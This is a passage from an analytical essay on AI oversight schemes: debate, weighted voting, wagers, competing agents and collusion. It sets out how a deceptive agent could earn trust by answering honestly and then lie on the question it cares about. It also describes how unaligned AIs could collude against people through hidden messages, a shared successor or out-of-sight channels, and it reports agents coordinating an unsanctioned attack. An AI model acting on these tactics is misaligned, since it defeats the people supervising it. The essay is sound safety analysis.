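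Irving and colleagues also consider using a new pair of agents at each step, with the judge deciding which of the two made the better statement. An agent at the seventh step then has no reason to defend a lie its side told at the second, so a strong debater can't easily build a deception over many turns. But judging each step is harder than judging the whole debate, just as an amateur can tell who won a game of Go but not which moves were mistakes. Games with many players are also harder to train for. And if the agents on one side share an aim outside the game, they may defend each other's lies anyway.

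A fourth variant is the graded score described earlier. Suppose a debater who is behind can argue honestly and score −0.2, or make a false claim with a 30% chance of scoring 0.4 and a 70% chance of scoring −0.8. The false claim is the better choice if only winning counts, because arguing honestly is sure to lose, but under graded scoring it is worse because it scores −0.44 on average. Graded scoring therefore discourages a losing debater from lying. It has little effect in the case that matters most here, where a strong liar expects to win and doesn't need to gamble.

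In AI debate, a debater needs to expose a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent made. Irving and colleagues treat this rule as part of the basic game, and it may be the most useful one for a weaker honest debater. If that debater faces 12 claims and has room for 50 words, it can pick the claim it is best able to refute. Competitive human debaters, by contrast, lose credit if they leave any of their opponent's arguments unanswered.

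The same rule applies to the honest side's mistakes. If a weaker debater makes 12 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, there is a 46% chance that at least one is wrong. With three claims, the chance is 14%, so the weaker debater should make few claims. Irving and colleagues also warn that a judge may keep believing an emotionally convincing point after the debater who made it has lost on another.

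### Evidence the judge can check

A gap in persuasion matters less when the judge can look at the evidence. If Bob can show the traveller the passport office's page on expedited service, Alice can't change its contents, however persuasive she is. Debating whether a coin landed heads is no use if nobody shows the judge the coin. For questions too large for the judge to take in, Irving and colleagues require that debaters be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. In a debate about whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports a theory of the early universe, for example, the debaters would show the judge small, genuine parts of the picture.

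The same method works for long answers. If a 100-page plan contains something dangerous, the honest debater can reveal the relevant lines and warn the judge while most of the plan stays hidden, but only if it knows which lines those are.

Judges can sometimes check reasoning about things they don't understand. In one example from the paper, two debaters disagree about whether "the free functor from Set to Group" is unique. They agree that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who has never heard of these terms can still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that looks logical but has a flaw the opponent misses. A more capable debater would presumably be better at this.

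A judge can also check each piece of evidence and still be misled by the whole. Suppose the question is how a partly random process, such as the spread of a disease, will usually turn out. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the result is extremely unlikely. One coin landing heads is unremarkable, but 100 in a row has a probability of less than 1 in 10³⁰. The honest debater can sometimes expose the trick by finding a measurement that behaves implausibly, or by presenting an equally plausible sequence that ends differently. However, Irving and colleagues point out that a dishonest debater could use the second tactic against a reasonable sequence.

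Checkable evidence is probably the best of these remedies for a gap in persuasiveness. It helps much less with a gap in knowledge, because the weaker debater still has to know which evidence to show.

### Giving better agents more votes

In a group deliberation, an honest agent that knows more than its colleagues can lose simply because they outnumber it, as the lone GPT agent did among Mistral agents. Weighted voting addresses this. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered groups whose members have identical objectives but different abilities. For a question with two possible answers, the best rule gives member *i* the weight

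*w*ᵢ = log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)),

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the member is right. The group adds up the weights behind each answer and picks the heavier side. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight. According to the pair's later paper, *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, the result also requires that the members' abilities are known, that they vote independently, and that the two alternatives are symmetric.

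Suppose eight older models are each right 70% of the time, and a new model is right 95% of the time. If each vote is weighted by the natural logarithm of the model's odds of being right, each older model has a weight of 0.85 and the new model has a weight of 2.94, about 3.5 times as much. The group is then right 96.7% of the time, compared with 93.5% with equal votes and 95% for the new model alone.

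Now suppose the new model has answered honestly until it reaches the question it cares about, and then it lies.

| New model's record | Its weight, in older models' votes | Group right if the new model stays as accurate | Group right if it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 (equal votes) | 93.5% | 80.6% |
| 95% | 3.5 | 96.7% | 55.2% |
| 99% | 5.4 | 99.1% | 25.5% |
| 99.9% | 8.2 | 99.9% | 0% |

Without the new model, the other eight would be right 87.4% of the time if they broke ties by tossing a coin. A perfect liar with a 99.9% record can outvote all eight together without having to persuade anybody.

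The weights are wrong even though the record is accurate. An agent that answers 999 questions correctly and lies on the thousandth is right 99.9% of the time. The formula assumes the error is equally likely on every question, but the agent chooses which question to lie on. Easy questions make this strategy easier still, because the agent gives up nothing by answering them correctly, and its record on them may be weak evidence of its ability on hard ones. The agent also violates the theorem's first condition, since it doesn't share the group's objective.

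If the new model has a 95% record, log-odds weights beat equal votes only when the chance that it will lie is below about 11%. A developer may be able to defend that figure for routine questions, but it is much harder to defend when the answer would affect the model's own future.

An agent that chooses when to be reliable is more dangerous than one that always lies. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) observes that if an expert is consistently wrong about a question with two answers, the group can do the opposite of what the expert recommends.

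In practice, the group also has to estimate each member's ability, a problem that *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) studies. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) imagines fallible judges doing the estimating. In its model, a judge who is right with probability *j* perceives an expert's ability *p* as

*jp* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *p*).

A judge who is right 80% of the time would see a 99.9% expert as about 80% reliable and a 70% expert as 62% reliable. In the group of nine, this judge would give the new model 2.8 votes instead of 8.2. The group would then be right 98.8% of the time while the new model was honest, about one percentage point less than with 8.2 votes. When the model lied, the group would be right 55.2% of the time instead of never.

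A weak judge's errors can therefore help by limiting how much trust any agent can earn. A developer could do the same deliberately by capping the weights. According to *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem or the Miracle* (2021), which compares optimal weights with bounded ones, optimal weights can cause problems in real situations. A cap reduces the damage, but if the new model has 2.8 votes and lies, the group still does far worse than it would without that model.

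### Wagers on the verdict

In Christiano's scheme with ten programs, the agents bet points on what their owner would conclude after hearing both sides. Betting has an advantage over weighting agents by their track records, because an agent can choose how much to stake on each question. An agent that knows little about most subjects but does know about expedited passports can bet heavily when that subject comes up.

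Wagers are vulnerable to a patient liar in much the same way as weighted votes. An agent that stakes a tenth of its current points on each even-odds bet will have 4.5 times its starting points if it wins 60 of 100 bets, and more than 33 times if it wins 70. A small advantage on easy questions can therefore give the agent much more influence, or computing time, on the important one. If lying on that question gets the agent something it values more than points, the prospect of losing them all won't deter it.

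Unlike weighted votes, wagers reward an agent for correctly predicting the judge's conclusion, even if that conclusion is wrong. Suppose every agent expects the new model to talk the owner into a harmful action. An honest agent that bets on the truth will lose its points. If the honest agents bet to win instead, every agent predicts the same verdict. The owner then sees no disagreement, skips the arguments and approves the harmful action.

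A developer could settle the wagers using facts that people can check later, when such facts exist, which would remove the reward for persuasion. This works for a claim that a program will run without errors next week, but not for a claim that a plan is safe when a mistake would be irreversible. Limits on the size of each stake would help for the same reason as caps on votes, and would have the same drawback.

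### Agents with different aims

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether a person can get good advice from several agents with different aims when none of them is aligned. In their main example, a doctor consults medical AI models that drug companies have built or sponsored. Each model's objective is partly the patient's recovery and partly getting the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug.

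Suppose four companies each make one drug, and each company's model values a sale of that drug at 0.2 on top of the patient's recovery. Averaged over the four models, the bonus is 0.05 whichever drug the doctor chooses, so it doesn't favour any drug and the models' average preferences match the doctor's.

The general condition is that some mix of the agents' interests comes close to the user's. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be how good action *a* is for the user when the state of the world is *y*, and let *U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) be how good it is for agent *i*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c* such that

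|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the world. All the values lie between 0 and 1. The user doesn't have to know the weights.

Each agent then commits to a rule for talking to the user, much as a company fixes a model's weights before releasing it. The user sees these rules, talks to the agents, and chooses an action. Collina and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse on average than they would with a perfectly aligned agent. The first version of the theorem assumes that a perfectly aligned agent could teach the user which action is best.

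To prove this, suppose the agents have settled on rules that leave the doctor badly informed. If any one of them switched to the rule that a perfectly aligned agent would use, the doctor would choose the best treatment, whichever agent switched. This would be better for the doctor and so for the mix of the agents' interests. At least one agent must therefore gain from switching, so the original rules weren't an equilibrium.

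Another version of the theorem drops the assumption about teaching. In it, the user tests all the agents and then deals only with the best one. If the chosen agent is much less helpful than it could be, a rival can gain by making a better offer. A further version covers users who don't always choose the best action, though it needs extra assumptions about what the user and the agents know.

The experiments mostly test whether the condition is plausible. Collina and colleagues created 100 versions of a model by rewording its instructions, and had them rate 1,000 ethical scenarios. The goal was to match the ratings of a model that stood in for the user, and the best weighted mix of the versions had about 52% less error than the best single version. For film ratings by real people, the error was about 75% lower. An unweighted average did worse than the best single version on the films, so the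 weights matter. In simulated markets of up to six agents, the user did at least as well as the theorem predicts. The researchers describe their experiments as very simple and stylized.

The theorem is less helpful for a capability gap than it looks, because it shows that competition can fix the agents' motives when their abilities are already equal. It assumes that all the agents have the same information and that any of them can adopt the most helpful rule. If only one company's model has the information that its drug can damage the heart, no rival can win the doctor over by disclosing it. The theorem also assumes that users draw the right conclusions from what they hear, so no agent can gain by being more persuasive.

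The theorem doesn't cover collusion either, since agents in a Nash equilibrium may still gain by changing their behaviour together. The condition on interests gives some protection, because if the mix matches the doctor's interests exactly, any deal that hurts the doctor also hurts at least one company with a positive weight in the mix, and the others would have to compensate it. But this protection disappears if the agents share an interest that the user doesn't. If all four companies prefer doctors to prescribe any drug at all rather than recommend exercise, every mix of their interests will include that preference. Likewise, if all the AI agents want less human supervision, no mix of their interests would match those of the people supervising them.

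### Whether unaligned agents would work together

Two unaligned agents can cooperate against people even if their own aims conflict. If each would get nothing while people stay in control, but would have an even chance of getting everything once people lose control, both prefer that people lose control. Only agents with exactly opposite aims would have no such deal to make, and debate's zero-sum rule makes the agents' aims opposite only within the game.

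Eric Drexler, who proposed organizing advanced AI as many specialized services instead of one all-purpose agent, argues that designers can prevent collusion. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder |
|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| A plot that works even if some agents stay out | A plot that fails unless every agent joins |
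| Similar agents, such as those with shared histories and aims | Different histories and opposing aims |
| Free communication between any two agents | Communication through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that other agents can observe | One-off decisions that others can barely observe |
| Agents that all know these circumstances | Agents that lack this shared knowledge |

Drexler says the conditions in the right-hand column are practical and often desirable anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will naturally get proposals from several different systems and have others criticize them. Any one critic might expose a plot, so the plotters would need all the critics to cooperate. A developer who wants stable results will use fixed models that don't remember earlier problems.

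Most of the schemes discussed so far look bad by this standard. A debate between two copies of one model has only two agents, and they are similar. In a group deliberation, members read each other's arguments for several rounds, which lets them correct each other but could also let them coordinate. Drexler's design would have to give up some of that discussion. It also depends on critics that can recognize a plot and convince people of it. If the only critic outside the plot is an older, weaker model, the plotters may not need its cooperation.

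The opposite case appears in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an online essay. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do most things people can. The essay begins with three arguments about agents far more intelligent than people:

1. Better reasoners reason more alike, so each could predict what the others would do and keep to a deal they had never discussed. Two criminals who know each other well might likewise invent the same alibi in separate rooms.
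2. The agents could agree to build a successor whose values were a weighted mix of their own, and inspect it to make sure that it would share the gains fairly. People couldn't join this agreement because they wouldn't know how to specify their own values or check the successor's.
3. The agents could hide messages in ordinary text that people wouldn't notice.

The essay's main argument depends on less extraordinary abilities. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker ones together because they can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail. In the essay's example, a tribe tries to play two colonial powers off against each other by making one of them a reasonable offer. That power then talks to its rival many times before it next meets the tribe, and the two powers find a deal that suits them both better.

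The disagreement with Drexler is largely about whether people can control how the agents communicate. The colonial powers could meet whenever they liked. They would have found it much harder to make a deal if the tribe had carried every message between them and could read it. A capability gap makes this control less reliable, because the weaker side may carry a message without understanding it. The argument about similar reasoning would still apply if people controlled communication perfectly, but it assumes that the agents can predict each other extremely well, and a history of human alliances isn't much evidence that they can.

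A reader commented on the essay that partly aligned agents might form a coalition with people, and the others a coalition against them, like the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. This is a fair objection to treating "the AIs" as one side. But the outcome would then depend on which coalition is more capable, so this doesn't help if the partly aligned agents are the weak ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are more pessimistic. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they say that AIs smart enough to matter will probably collude. They imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths split into warring factions. The children use a chest of treasure to reward anyone who reports a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest. The danger is greatest if the children ask for help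 with a ritual that would make them rulers forever. Similarly, unaligned agents would have the most reason to collude when people were about to build an aligned superintelligence.

They also ask whether the monitoring agents would be smart enough to understand every trick, yet limited enough that nobody has to worry about their loyalty. This question, which is about the capability gap, is the strongest part of their answer. The rest relies heavily on the analogy, which assumes that the children can't limit what the factions can reach or how they communicate, while Drexler's proposal is about exactly those limits. His conditions seem a good reason to expect that designers can make collusion harder among moderately capable systems, but they don't establish that the limits would hold against agents much more capable than the people and programs enforcing them.

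AI agents have already coordinated without permission in at least one case, though not in a debate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on the company Hugging Face.

### When copies share a flaw

Unaligned agents may also be a majority from the start. Suppose a developer thinks each training process has a 20% chance of producing an unaligned model. If a group has nine members, each trained independently, the chance that at least five are unaligned is about 2%. If all nine are copies of one model, the chance is 20%, because either all of them are unaligned or none are. If the group has three copies of each of three independently trained models, the chance is about 10%.

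Adding more copies doesn't reduce this risk. Testing a second copy would also provide little independent evidence, because a flaw that stays hidden in the first will probably stay hidden in the second. A flaw might appear only in unusual circumstances, such as a chance to escape supervision, and then appear in every copy at once.

Models from different developers could also share flaws if they learned from similar data or developers trained them in similar ways. Collina and colleagues show that many imperfect attempts at alignment will average out if each agent's interests equal the user's plus independent errors. By their formula, with 10 possible actions and 10 states of the world, 415 agents are enough for a 95% chance that the average is within 0.1 of the user's interests for every action in every state. Fewer may be enough in practice. But if every agent also has the same bias, the average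 keeps that bias however many agents there are.

The easiest way to achieve parity is to use copies of one model, but copies share the same flaws. Models with different origins are less likely to fail together, though they will usually differ in ability, and the most capable may be the unaligned one.
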